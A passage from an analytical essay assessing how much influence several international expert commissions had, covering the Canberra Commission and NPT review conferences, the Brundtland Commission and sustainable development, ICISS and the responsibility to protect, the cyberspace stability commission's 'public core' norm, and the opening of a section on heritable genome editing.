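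The 2010 conference adopted a plan of 64 actions, 22 of them on disarmament (Meyer, 2011, *The 2010 NPT Review Conference*). Its *Final Document* (2010) builds explicitly on the steps agreed in 2000. It sets no limit on warheads and no deadline for no-first-use pledges. Members agreed to hold a Middle East conference in 2012, as the commission had requested, but Arab states had been pressing for progress on this since 1995, so the agreement is poor evidence of the commission's influence.

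Evans wrote in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* that the conference made negligible gains in strengthening the treaty and "very slight indeed" gains elsewhere, except possibly for the Middle East meeting. His assessment deserves weight because he had put months of work into the conference. The conference would probably have agreed on something without him. Beforehand, many people feared that the treaty was falling apart, and the new American president, Barack Obama, wanted to prevent that (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2016).

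The Middle East meeting never took place, and the 2025 targets have also lapsed. The world still has roughly 12,000 warheads.

### Three failed conferences

NPT members have not agreed on a final document at a review conference since 2010. In 2015 the United States blocked consensus over another proposal for a Middle East conference. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without a vote because its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

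A commission's advice on disarmament could hardly have settled these regional disputes, but the five nuclear powers had already removed much of that advice from the 2026 draft. Flatoff and Kimball found that they worked together to delete specific commitments while accusing each other of bad faith. Early versions mentioned a successor to the last American-Russian arms treaty and a halt to producing bomb material. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the final version omitted both. In *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Chatham House judged that even the unadopted draft was significantly weaker than earlier commitments.

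Rauf predicted in 2000 that backtracking would cause more trouble than before, because states without nuclear weapons now had a set of agreed benchmarks. Those states have used the benchmarks at each conference since, with little effect on arsenals.

### The 2017 prohibition treaty

In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans its members from having the weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined. Peace and Health Blog's *Thirty years on* (2026) calls the Canberra report a core reference for the debate on abolition, including during the treaty's negotiation, but gives no document or testimony to support this. The blog belongs to International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, whose co-president Ron McCoy was a Canberra commissioner.

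McCoy is a better link between the commission and the treaty than any the blog offers. In 2005 he proposed the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017 for its work towards the treaty. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and South Africa, all members of the New Agenda Coalition, were among the six states that led the move to negotiate the treaty.

Most of the treaty's wording seems to come from other sources. Its preamble repeats the International Court of Justice's sentence on the duty to negotiate. The preamble also includes a warning about a detonation "by accident, miscalculation or design". Evans and Kawaguchi used those words in 2009, but by 2017 many governments and campaigners were also using them.

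The Canberra commissioners wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarmament first and then carry it out in stages, with no state feeling less safe at any point. Supporters of the 2017 treaty had given up waiting for the nuclear powers and hoped to stigmatise the weapons without those states' consent. The failure of the Canberra approach probably did more to produce the treaty than the commission's report did. McCoy proposed his campaign in the year that an NPT conference collapsed.

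### The six steps after thirty years

*Thirty years on* also says that states have implemented none of the commission's recommendations. That is too harsh, since states have carried out some of them at least partly, but they did little or nothing because of the commission.

The United States and Russia never took their missiles off alert, and both can still fire some of them within minutes. In 2009 the Evans-Kawaguchi commission estimated that each had over 2,000 weapons ready for immediate launch, with four to eight minutes for a president to decide. Britain did relax its posture, announcing in 1998 that its patrolling submarine would normally need several days' notice to fire.

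No nuclear power has separated its warheads from its missiles in response to the Canberra Commission's 1996 report. China long stored most of its warheads separately, but it began doing so before the report, and it now probably keeps some on missiles in peacetime.

The United States has cut the number of nuclear bombs it keeps in Europe from several hundred to about a hundred. The commissioners wanted all of them returned to the United States, but at the 2026 conference several West European governments defended keeping them. Russia says it moved shorter-range weapons into Belarus in 2023.

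Of the commission's recommended steps, states came closest to carrying out the one on ending nuclear testing. All five nuclear-weapon states had stopped testing by the end of July 1996, two weeks before the commission reported, and the test-ban treaty opened for signature that September. Evans says the commission gave the treaty momentum and respectability, but negotiators had nearly finished the text by August, so Dhanapala is more convincing when he says the commission cannot claim credit. The treaty is still not in force, partly because the US Senate rejected it in 1999. None of the five is known to have resumed explosive tests before the 2026 conference, but by then the United States had accused Russia and China of testing and threatened to resume its own tests.

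The United States and Russia also negotiated further cuts, as the commission had asked. In 1996 they had a pending agreement to limit each side to 3,000–3,500 deployed strategic warheads, and the commission suggested going below 2,000. New START, signed in 2010, set the limit at 1,550. But both governments had been negotiating such treaties for decades and had their own reasons to retire old weapons. The Bush administration rejected the thirteen steps but still signed a treaty cutting deployed warheads in 2002, so these cuts did not depend on accepting the commission's programme. New START expired in February 2026 with no replacement, leaving the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years.

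China is the only one of the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states to have promised, in 1964, never to use nuclear weapons first. In 2010 the Obama administration gave the commissioners part of what they wanted by promising not to use nuclear weapons against NPT members that had none and were complying with the treaty. The first draft at the 2026 conference mentioned no-first-use pledges, but the reference was removed before the talks collapsed.

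## Sustainable development and the responsibility to protect

The Canberra commissioners got a phrase into an NPT document, but few people outside disarmament circles would recognise it. Two other commissions' phrases became far better known. The World Commission on Environment and Development, chaired by Gro Harlem Brundtland, made "sustainable development" a common term in 1987. The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty coined "the responsibility to protect" in its report *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001). These commissions are the standard examples of agenda-setting and norm diffusion. Although neither dealt with a single technology, they show what governments do when a commission's idea spreads about as far as an idea can.

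The Canadian foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy founded the later commission, usually called ICISS, and its chairs were Evans and the Algerian diplomat Mohamed Sahnoun, who had served under Brundtland. *International commissions as norm entrepreneurs* (Madokoro, 2019) shows that all three took Brundtland's commission as their model. It had combined two positions that seemed incompatible, and they hoped to do the same for sovereignty and intervention.

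### How Brundtland joined growth to environmental protection

The UN General Assembly called for Brundtland's commission in December 1983, when environmental protection divided rich and poor countries. Many governments of poor countries suspected that those which had grown rich by burning coal and clearing forests now wanted to stop others from doing the same. Many environmentalists thought that continued growth would exhaust the planet's resources no matter who benefited.

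The commissioners answered that economic growth and environmental protection depended on each other. A family too poor to buy fuel cuts down the nearest trees. Without trees, rain washes the soil away, harvests fall and the family becomes poorer. Protecting the forest therefore requires raising incomes, and incomes cannot keep rising once the soil is gone. The commissioners defined sustainable development as development that meets present needs without leaving future generations unable to meet theirs. This definition let them call for both faster growth in poor countries and stronger environmental protection in the same report.

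Conservation organisations had used the term "sustainable development" in their World Conservation Strategy of 1980, before the Brundtland Commission took it up. But a finance minister who wanted growth had little reason to trust conservationists, and more reason to trust a commission that included ministers from poor countries.

The definition works well for a fishery, where a country can let its fleet grow until the annual catch equals what the stock replaces. It is less helpful for a mine that would pay for schools but poison a river, because it provides no way to weigh one against the other. This vagueness made the phrase easy to adopt, because a mining minister and an environmental campaigner could both endorse it and still disagree about the mine.

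### From the report to Rio

The commissioners suggested that the UN hold a conference to follow up their report. The General Assembly welcomed the report in December 1987, and two years later it decided to hold the conference in Brazil in 1992. The official name, the UN Conference on Environment and Development, echoed the commission's. The conference had an unusually direct link to the report because the man who ran it, Maurice Strong of Canada, had been one of Brundtland's commissioners.

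Evans's claim that the commission "directly generated" the Rio summit is slightly too strong. The UN had held its first large environmental conference in Stockholm in 1972 and a follow-up in Nairobi in 1982, so it would probably have held another in 1992 without the commission. That conference might have looked more like Stockholm, where the only heads of government were Palme, as host, and Indira Gandhi of India. More than a hundred national leaders went to Rio, partly because the Cold War had ended, but also because poor countries had a better reason to attend a conference about development than one about pollution.

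At Rio, governments adopted a long non-binding programme called Agenda 21. They also declared that development must meet the needs of "present and future generations", which is close to the commission's definition. Evans also counts the convention on biodiversity and the later Kyoto agreement on climate among the results. But separate groups of negotiators had drafted the biodiversity convention and the climate convention on which Kyoto built, with Rio serving mainly as a deadline. The IPCC's first assessment also influenced the climate talks more than Brundtland did.

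While the Brundtland commission was at work, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984, and a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in April 1986. The commissioners cited both as evidence of urgency, and the accidents surely won them readers. But governments responded with rules about accidents. By September 1986 members of the International Atomic Energy Agency had adopted conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping the countries affected, which left the commissioners to urge ratification. In October the US Congress passed a law requiring companies to tell local people about hazardous chemicals. Governments did not need the commission to take these steps, and neither accident gave anyone a reason to link environmental protection to growth in poor countries. Without Bhopal and Chernobyl, the commission would probably have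 written much the same report, but fewer people would have read it.

### The ozone protocol as a case of over-crediting

Evans also credits the commission with "helping the establishment" of the Montreal Protocol on ozone, which states signed in September 1987. But the talks had been going on for years when the commissioners published their report that April, and negotiators were already discussing the 50 per cent cut that they later adopted.

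Norway was among the states pressing for strong controls while Brundtland was prime minister, which a defender of Evans could cite. But Norway had taken that position before she returned to office in 1986, so neither she nor her commission can explain it.

Evans was not a member of the Brundtland Commission, so he had no personal credit to gain from the claim. The mistake is easy to make because people tend to credit a famous report with whatever good happened around the same time.

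The phrase "sustainable development" has spread very widely. Governments wrote it into the 1994 agreement that founded the World Trade Organization and into the European Union's treaties in 1997, and in 2015 all UN members adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals. This is strong evidence that the norm spread, regardless of how states treated their forests and rivers.

### From a right to a responsibility

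ICISS faced a harder disagreement. In 1994 the Security Council had failed to stop a genocide in Rwanda, although UN troops were in the country. In 1999, without the Council's permission, NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop abuses in Kosovo. Supporters of such action claimed a "right of humanitarian intervention", but many former colonies remembered that European powers had described conquest in similar terms. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, asked governments that rejected intervention how they would respond to another Rwanda. Canada set up ICISS in September 2000 to find an answer. Annan supported the plan but, by Axworthy's account, doubted that it would work under the UN.

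Evans proposed the phrase "responsibility to protect" at the commission's first meeting, before its 12 members had discussed what the report should contain. They tried it out on more than 200 officials, campaigners and scholars at meetings around the world. Madokoro finds that people at these meetings, including those from developing countries, mostly received it well. The commissioners also stopped using the word "humanitarian" for military action, because aid organisations such as the Red Cross did not want their work associated with armies.

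The commissioners objected to the phrase "right to intervene" because it directs attention to the intervening states and away from the people in danger. It also leaves out prevention and rebuilding, and it makes anyone who disagrees look inhumane. They proposed instead that every state has a responsibility to protect its own people from mass killing. If a state cannot or will not do so, or is doing the killing itself, the responsibility passes to other states. Those states should try to prevent the killing, react if prevention fails, and help the country rebuild. On this view, sovereignty and protection conflict only in extreme cases, since other states have no grounds to override a government that protects its people, with or without foreign help.

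The commissioners admitted that new wording would not be enough to decide when to use force, so they added rules for using it. There must be large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, either under way or imminent. The intervening states must mainly intend to stop the suffering, have good reason to think that peaceful measures would fail, and use no more force than they need. They must also have a reasonable chance of success without doing more harm than good.

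The commissioners wanted states to ask the Security Council for permission in every case. If it refused, states could turn to the General Assembly or a regional organisation, and the commissioners warned the Council that some might act without its permission. In *The Birth of R2P*, Evans (2026) recalls that this issue held up agreement until the last hour of the last meeting. He and Lee Hamilton, a former American congressman, settled it in a private room.

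### How the idea reached the World Summit

The report appeared in December 2001, when governments were preoccupied with the attacks of 11 September. Canada tried to get the General Assembly to take it up in 2002 but failed. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 convinced many developing countries that powerful states would use any such principle as a pretext.

The idea survived because Annan created a High-Level Panel in 2003 to advise on UN reform and appointed Evans, who made the responsibility to protect his priority. In *A More Secure World* (2004), the 16 panel members endorsed it as an "emerging norm". They clearly worked from the ICISS report, since both documents contain nearly the same sentence, that the task is not to find alternatives to the Security Council but to make it "work better than it has". Evans had brought his own commission's idea to a panel that was preparing proposals for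 a summit of world leaders, so the panel's endorsement was not independent support for ICISS.

Luck may also have played a part. Qian Qichen, a former Chinese foreign minister, said nothing when the panel checked whether it had consensus, though his worried aides kept touching his sleeve. The other members took his silence as agreement. Evans thinks Qian probably meant to agree but is still not sure he was paying attention.

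Annan included the responsibility to protect in his own proposals, and the World Summit adopted it in September 2005 as part of a 178-paragraph document. Evans gives most credit to sub-Saharan African states, which told other developing countries that indifference to mass killing was worse than intervention. Canada's ambassador, Allan Rock, had made the idea his priority, but he later wondered whether states would have accepted it if it had been the only subject on the agenda. States usually adopt a norm one at a time. They adopted this one all at once, as part of a package, so their unanimity is weak evidence of how firmly they believed in it.

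### What states removed

| | ICISS, 2001 | High-Level Panel, 2004 | World Summit, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for force | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, including through neglect or state collapse | Genocide, other large-scale killing, ethnic cleansing or serious violations of the laws of war | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing or crimes against humanity |
| The state's failure | It is "unwilling or unable" to act | It is "powerless or unwilling" to act | It "manifestly" fails, and peaceful means are inadequate |
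| Other states' duty | To prevent, react and rebuild | A collective responsibility, with force only through the Security Council | To use peaceful means; they are "prepared" to use force case by case |
| Tests before using force | Right intention, last resort, proportional means, reasonable prospects | Five similar tests | None |
| The veto | Permanent members should not use it to block protection unless their vital interests are at stake | Permanent members should pledge not to use it in cases of genocide | No mention |
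| If the Council refuses | General Assembly or regional organisations | Reform the Council | No mention |

The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* acknowledges that states left out some of ICISS's proposals. Evans concedes that they dropped the tests for using force but sees "no substance" in the criticism that the summit fell short of the commission's aspirations. His own report suggests that it did fall short. ICISS had asked the General Assembly for a resolution with four elements. States fully accepted one, that sovereignty implies responsibility. They accepted parts of two others, the international duties and the threshold for force, and rejected the tests. ICISS had also asked the Security Council to agree guidelines and limit the veto, and the Council did neither.

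States wanted different parts removed. The United States refused any obligation to act, and it resisted, as did Russia and China, criteria that would restrict the Security Council's choices. Many developing countries opposed any wording that gave outsiders a general "responsibility to protect", so the summit text uses that phrase only for a state's duty to its own people and gives other states a responsibility "to help".

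*The Responsibility to Protect and the New Moral Minimum*, an essay from the New Lines Institute, describes the result as both a license to protect people and a leash on intervention. The weaker wording also had advantages. *International Responsibility as Solidarity* (2015) argues that the negotiators could agree because they had shifted the subject from intervention to assistance, which also made it easier to present robust UN peacekeeping as a way to carry out the responsibility to protect. States would almost certainly have rejected the full ICISS version. But peacekeepers usually need the host government's consent, so the compromise was least useful against a government that was killing its own people. If such a government had an ally with a Security Council veto, states still faced the problem they had before Kosovo, which had led Canada to create the commission.

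### Libya and afterwards

In February 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces fired on protesters in Libya. The Security Council imposed sanctions that month, and on 17 March it authorised states to use "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, short of occupying the country. Evans wrote in 2013 that the Council had directly invoked the responsibility to protect, and he credited ICISS and the High-Level Panel with the change since Rwanda.

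The two resolutions only partly support him. In both, the Council referred to the Libyan authorities' responsibility to protect Libyans, but it mentioned no responsibility of other states. It took its power to authorise force from Chapter VII of the UN Charter, as it had for Somalia in 1992, long before ICISS existed.

The Council did do something new in Libya by authorising force against the wishes of a functioning government. The idea of a responsibility to protect may have made this easier. But the Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone five days earlier, and China cited the League's position when explaining its abstention. The League's request is therefore a better documented cause than the commission's report.

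NATO aircraft kept attacking until rebels overthrew Gaddafi and killed him in October. Russia, China and several other states complained that NATO had used its permission to protect civilians to change a government. In November Brazil proposed a principle of "responsibility while protecting", under which intervening states would exhaust peaceful means first, keep force proportionate and answer to the Council. These conditions resembled the tests that states had removed in 2005. Agreed tests would have given the Council a standard for judging whether the campaign had gone too far, though they might not have restrained NATO.

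From October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a series of resolutions on Syria, and Russia's ambassador pointed to Libya as a reason. The Secretary-General still reports on the responsibility to protect, and the United Nations' *Key documents on the Responsibility to Protect* includes a 2025 report on its first twenty years. States were unanimous in 2005, but when the General Assembly voted in 2021 on making the subject a permanent agenda item, 115 were in favour, 15 were against and 28 abstained. Evans wrote in 2026 that the idea is still the only credible basis for a global consensus on mass atrocities, though the reality falls short of what its authors hoped.

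### Do words matter if conduct stays the same?

In *Whither the Responsibility to Protect?*, Bellamy (2006) reports that critics thought the summit's declaration would make little practical difference to the people in most danger. The critics have a good argument, because states choose which words to accept, and those they accepted in 2005 obliged them to do nothing new. Other proposals fared better at the same summit. Tanner notes that the High-Level Panel's recommendations led to a Peacebuilding Commission and a Human Rights Council, which have members, meetings and staff.

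A popular phrase may even do harm if it lets a company or government look responsible without changing what it does. In a passage from the main scholarly collection on commissions, quoted in Policy Options, Heather Smith concedes that sustainable development has not fundamentally altered the state of the world. But she argues that ideas have power even when people use them for "greenwashing".

Greenwashing, like the American excuses for keeping landmines, is at least a sign that a norm exists. Having to make excuses can change how a state behaves if someone has the authority to reject bad ones. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled on a dam project that Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed on in 1977. The judges cited sustainable development and told Hungary and Slovakia to look again at the power plant's effects on the environment. A government could no longer dismiss environmental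 concerns on the grounds that the treaty was older. Even so, the two countries could not agree on how to carry out the ruling.

The Security Council, not a court, judges whether states may use force in response to mass atrocities, and its permanent members can veto any judgement against themselves or their allies. They can also invoke the "responsibility to protect" for their own purposes, as Russia's foreign minister did in 2008 to defend the invasion of Georgia.

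The best evidence of changed conduct comes from Kenya, a case without military force. More than 1,000 people died there after a disputed election in December 2007. Annan, who had by then left the UN, negotiated a power-sharing agreement within two months, and he later said that he had seen the crisis in terms of the responsibility to protect. A response to Bellamy's later work, published by the Carnegie Council, objects that Kenya was the only crisis he discussed that began after the 2005 summit. The objection is fair, because a norm could not have prevented killings that started before states adopted it. But Kenya is only one case, and diplomats had mediated in many civil conflicts before anyone used the phrase.

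The Brundtland Commission appears to have had more influence than ICISS. It changed what governments discussed and gave the Rio summit its subject, though there is much less evidence that it affected the environment. ICISS gave states a less divisive way to discuss mass killing, and probably made it harder for a government to argue openly that mass killing within its borders is an internal matter. There is little evidence that states have protected more people as a result.

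Governments can also accept the idea and still block action. In November 2024, 14 of the 15 members of the UN Security Council supported a resolution on protecting civilians in Sudan's civil war, but Russia vetoed it. Russia's delegate argued that Sudan's own government was responsible for protecting civilians, which is almost exactly what states had agreed in the first sentence of the 2005 text.

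## The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace

From 2017 to 2019, the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC) advised states and companies on limiting cyber operations, in which one party breaks into or disables another's computers. Its best-known proposal was that nobody should damage the "public core" of the internet, the shared systems that nearly all networks depend on. The phrase entered European law within two years. It refers to particular cables, routers and servers, so states' actions are easier to compare with it than with "sustainable development".

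The UN was already working on the problem through its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a small body of national officials who meet in private. In 2015 the GGE agreed on 11 voluntary norms, including one against damaging other states' critical infrastructure. The group's next round ended in 2017 without a report, apparently because members disagreed about how the laws of war apply to cyber operations (Broeders, 2021, *The (im)possibilities of addressing election interference and the public core*).

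### A Dutch idea with international members

The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank, organised the GCSC with early support from Microsoft, the Internet Society and the Dutch foreign ministry. The commission's final report, *Advancing Cyberstability* (2019), calls the GCSC a civil society initiative. But a member wrote in *Eight norms for stability in cyberspace* (The Strategist, 2019) that the Dutch government had convened it, and the Dutch foreign minister was its patron at the launch.

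Marina Kaljurand, a former Estonian foreign minister, was an early chair of the GCSC. Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, and Latha Reddy, a former Indian deputy national security adviser, were its final co-chairs. The 28 commissioners came from 16 countries and included former diplomats and intelligence officials, network engineers, a Microsoft executive and the founder of two hacker conferences. The organisers wanted engineers and companies because they build and run most of the internet and are often the first to respond to an attack. Martha Finnemore, who co-wrote the theory of norm life cycles, was one of the advisers, so the GCSC had expert advice on the role of norm entrepreneurs.

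Broeders proposed the idea of the public core in *The Public Core of the Internet*, a 2015 study for a Dutch government advisory council. The Netherlands included it in its international cyber strategy in February 2017, the month the GCSC was launched, so the commission deserves no credit for Dutch policy. Its sponsor probably hoped that it would endorse the idea. The commission could add a sentence that other governments might sign and support from people outside the Netherlands.

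### What the public core includes

The GCSC published its call to protect the internet's public core in New Delhi on 21 November 2017, according to HCSS's *Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace Proposes Call* (2017). The commission asked states and everyone else not to carry out or tolerate operations that "intentionally and substantially" damage the core's "general availability or integrity". A footnote in GCSC's *Call to Protect the Public Core of the Internet* listed routing, the domain name system, certificates and communications cables as parts of the core.

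Routing moves data between the tens of thousands of networks that make up the internet. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), and the neighbours mostly accept the announcement and pass it on. In 2008 Pakistan's main telecom company tried to block YouTube within the country by announcing a false route to it. The announcement leaked abroad, routers in other countries preferred the false route, and much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan and never reached YouTube.

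The domain name system (DNS) translates a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a computer. A user's computer usually sends the name to a nearby server, which can look up the address by starting from the root zone, a master list of the servers for endings such as .org. If the name servers fail, browsers cannot find a website even if it is running normally. This happened to many large sites in 2016, when attackers used hacked cameras and other devices to flood Dyn, an American DNS company, with requests.

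Certificates let a browser check that it has reached the real site. A certificate authority vouches for the site's cryptographic key, so anyone who breaks into the authority can impersonate other sites. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and somebody used a false Google certificate to spy on users in Iran. The cables are the simplest part of the core. They run on land and under the sea, and this part also includes the landing stations where sea cables come ashore.

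Broeders wanted to keep the core small so that as many states as possible would support it. In the Observer Research Foundation's *The Protection of the Public Core of the Internet*, he described a "lowest common denominator approach", limited to roughly what the internet needs to function. The GCSC defined the core more broadly. It asked experts to rate types of infrastructure from 0 (unworthy of special protection) to 10 (essential to protect). Every type scored between 6.02 and 9.01, according to the GCSC's *Definition of the Public Core, to Which the Norm Applies* (2018), and the commission adopted four broad categories. Its final report added wireless networks, widely used software and data centres, so a government could reasonably ask what the definition excluded.

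### From New Delhi to Brussels and New York

Parts of the sentence appear in the French Foreign Ministry's *Paris Call*, a declaration open to states, companies and other groups, and in the EU's Cybersecurity Act. They also appear in two UN reports, one from the GGE and the other from an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which all UN members could join.

| Date | Document | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
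| November 2017 | GCSC's Call | Nobody should damage the "general availability or integrity of the public core" |
| November 2018 | Paris Call | Supporters will work together to prevent such damage, in almost the same words |
| April 2019 | EU Cybersecurity Act | An EU agency will help with policies to sustain the core's "general availability or integrity" |
| March 2021 | OEWG report | States mention trying to ensure "the general availability and integrity of the Internet" |
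| May 2021 | GGE report | Concern about attacks on "technical infrastructure essential to the general availability or integrity of the Internet" |

The Paris Call almost certainly copied the GCSC, which France was helping to fund. But the GCSC had asked everyone not to cause damage, while supporters of the Paris Call promised only to help prevent it. In *Global Commission Signs the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace*, the GCSC counted six of its norms in the text. That overstates its influence, because it had published only two of them, on the public core and on elections, before the month of the Call's launch. The others covered familiar subjects such as basic security precautions. China, Russia and the United States did not join at the launch, according to the Inquirer's *France seeks global talks on cyberspace security* (2018). The United States joined in 2021, but China and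 Russia have not.

The EU law drew on both Dutch sources. Recital 23 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/881 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) describes the core as "main protocols and infrastructure, which are a global public good", exactly as Broeders did in 2015. Article 5 uses the GCSC's phrase "general availability or integrity". Broeders used similar words in a 2017 article and also advised the GCSC, so it is unclear who wrote them first. Marietje Schaake, a GCSC commissioner, was then a Dutch member of the European Parliament, which had to approve the law. She may have brought the wording into the law, though Dutch officials could also have proposed it.

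GCSC's *European Union Embeds Protection of the Public Core of the Internet* (2019) welcomed the law as a clear commitment to protect the core, but the commitment is narrower than this suggests. The relevant article of the consolidated text (European Union, 2025) gives the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the task of assisting governments with policies on the core. It places no prohibitions on intelligence services or armies, and EU treaties leave national security to the member states. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a replacement law that keeps the term "public core". The new recital no longer mentions the root zone, and it says ENISA should work within the existing system of internet governance.

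States at the UN kept the commission's idea without using its term. Dutch diplomats had asked the OEWG to use the GCSC's norm as guidance for applying the existing norm on critical infrastructure. The OEWG's report, as quoted by the Cyber Policy Portal, contains only a passing clause about the internet's availability and integrity. The UN GGE (2021) put its version in a list of threats. Its wording seems to combine two of the commission's texts, since the GCSC's norm on elections refers to "technical infrastructure essential to elections". Neither UN group added a norm to the 11 agreed in 2015.

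The term probably failed because it had become part of a dispute about who should run the internet. The Dutch strategy said the core had elements of a public good that "transcends individual sovereign and private interests". The GCSC (2022) later wrote that its norm supported the current model of internet governance, in which companies and engineers share control with governments. Russia and China have long wanted governments to have more control, and they could agree that the internet should keep working without accepting that model.

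### The proposals that states left alone

The GCSC's final report contained eight norms. Besides the public core, they covered:

- attacks on election systems
- tampering with products before they reach users
- taking over the public's devices to form botnets, networks of hacked machines that an attacker controls
- government decisions on whether to disclose software flaws
- companies' duty to reduce flaws in their products
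- laws requiring basic security precautions
- offensive operations by private groups

States were least interested in the norms that would have restricted their own agencies. The Paris Call does not mention botnets, and it replaces the commission's proposed ban on tampering with a general goal of secure supply chains. In September 2024 the FBI said it had disrupted a botnet of more than 200,000 consumer devices, run by a Chinese company with links to the Chinese government.

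Intelligence agencies collect software flaws to break into opponents' systems. The GCSC wanted every government to publish a procedure for deciding when to tell the manufacturer about a flaw, with disclosure as the default. The United States already had such a procedure. The Paris Call encourages responsible disclosure only in general terms. In 2021, China adopted a rule that requires companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, which gives the state early knowledge of them.

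The commissioners also recommended that companies and campaigners join governments in a permanent forum, and that independent organisations record violations. Some private groups publish such records, but governments did not set up the kind of forum the GCSC wanted.

### Cables, routes and names since 2021

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, Russian military hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Users in several European countries lost their connections, and a German company lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines. In May, the EU condemned the attack as contrary to what all UN members expect of responsible states. Its statement did not mention the public core, although the EU had put the term into law three years earlier. One company's satellite network may fall outside the definition,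 which would justify the omission.

The GCSC's definition of the "public core" of the internet plainly includes undersea cables. On 25 December 2024 the tanker Eagle S dragged its anchor across the Gulf of Finland and cut a power cable and four telecommunications cables. The EU condemned any deliberate destruction of "critical infrastructure", using the older UN term rather than the GCSC's. Finnish prosecutors charged three of the ship's officers, who denied wrongdoing, and in October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. Nobody has proved intent, and operators rerouted the traffic through other cables, so it would be hard to show that the damage was either intentional or substantial in the GCSC's sense.

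Around the start of May 2022, internet traffic from the occupied Ukrainian city of Kherson began to pass through Russian networks, which allowed Russia to monitor and censor it. The interference with routing was deliberate but limited to one region. In August 2025, American agencies and partners in twelve other countries warned that Chinese state hackers had broken into large backbone routers at telecom companies around the world to spy. Spying through the core does not breach the norm as long as the core keeps working.

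Four days after Russia invaded, Ukraine made the most direct request to interfere with the name system when it asked ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the root zone, to revoke Russia's .ru domain. ICANN refused, saying that it must stay neutral and has no power to impose sanctions. The engineers' own rules, which were much older than the GCSC, protected the core in this case.

No state is known to have deliberately disabled the internet's core worldwide, either before or since 2017, so the absence of such attacks since then is not evidence that the norm changed anyone's behaviour. The GCSC also did not remain in place to point out possible breaches. Its secretariat closed after December 2021, according to HCSS's *Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC)*, two months before the Viasat attack.

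In July 2025 a second OEWG finished its work by consensus. The UN OEWG (2025) recalled that states had agreed to be guided by the earlier reports, so the 2021 wording on the internet's availability remains among the agreed texts. The group again added no norm. A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, replaced it and began work in 2026. UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) lists dedicated thematic groups among the mechanism's parts, and a state could raise the public core there. But governments run the mechanism, and any one of them can object to the accreditation of a company or campaign group.

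### Did the norm spread because it forbade so little?

A sceptic could say that major powers accepted the norm because they gave up nothing by doing so. Every large economy depends on the internet, and an attack on its core would probably hurt the attacker too. Broeders acknowledges that the words "intentionally and substantially" account for the many states that let their spies and soldiers use the core's systems. The GCSC's final report openly says that states supporting the norm may still carry out limited operations that do not substantially affect the general population. How governments treated the other norms also supports the sceptic's view, since they ignored a ban on botnets, which some of them use.

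The commissioners could reply that a rule is easier to agree on before anyone needs it, because a state that has built a weapon and trained people to use it has something to lose from a ban. In 1995 states banned laser weapons designed to blind people before any army was known to have used them widely in war, and the ban has largely held. As an example of foresight, Broeders cites a memo about computer viruses and denial-of-service attacks that the US National Security Agency wrote in 1985, three years before the first major internet worm. He also argues that attackers could do far more damage through routing or the DNS than anyone has done so far.

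The reply is a good defence of proposing the norm, but it does not show that it works. States wrote the laser ban into a treaty that defines the forbidden weapon, but the public core norm is voluntary, its scope has changed, and governments have condemned the closest test cases in other terms. If they keep doing so, an attacker will have little reason to expect a stronger response to damaging the core than to damaging a power station.

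A major power may also want to do what the norm forbids, contrary to the sceptic's claim. In June 2023 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that Russia no longer had any reason, even a moral one, not to destroy its enemies' seabed cables. He justified this by alleging Western complicity in the explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022.

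## Expert commissions on heritable human genome editing

The cyber commissioners proposed their norm before any state was known to have attacked the internet's core. Experts on genome editing also gave their main warning early, in 2015, but He Jiankui, a scientist in China, ignored it and announced in November 2018 that he had created the first gene-edited babies. Two expert bodies then advised states on how to respond, and several states changed their rules, but the scandal influenced most of those changes more than the advice did.

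### What heritable editing is and why scientists feared it

Genome editing changes DNA at a chosen place. The best-known tool, CRISPR, uses a short strand of RNA to guide an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, which the enzyme cuts. When the cell repairs the cut, it may disable a gene or take in a new sequence. Doctors already use CRISPR on patients' blood cells to treat sickle cell disease, and patients do not pass those changes to their children. In heritable editing, somebody changes an embryo, egg or sperm and uses it to start a pregnancy. The child's own eggs or sperm may then carry the change to later generations. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) distinguishes this from editing embryos that stay in the laboratory, which several countries allow.

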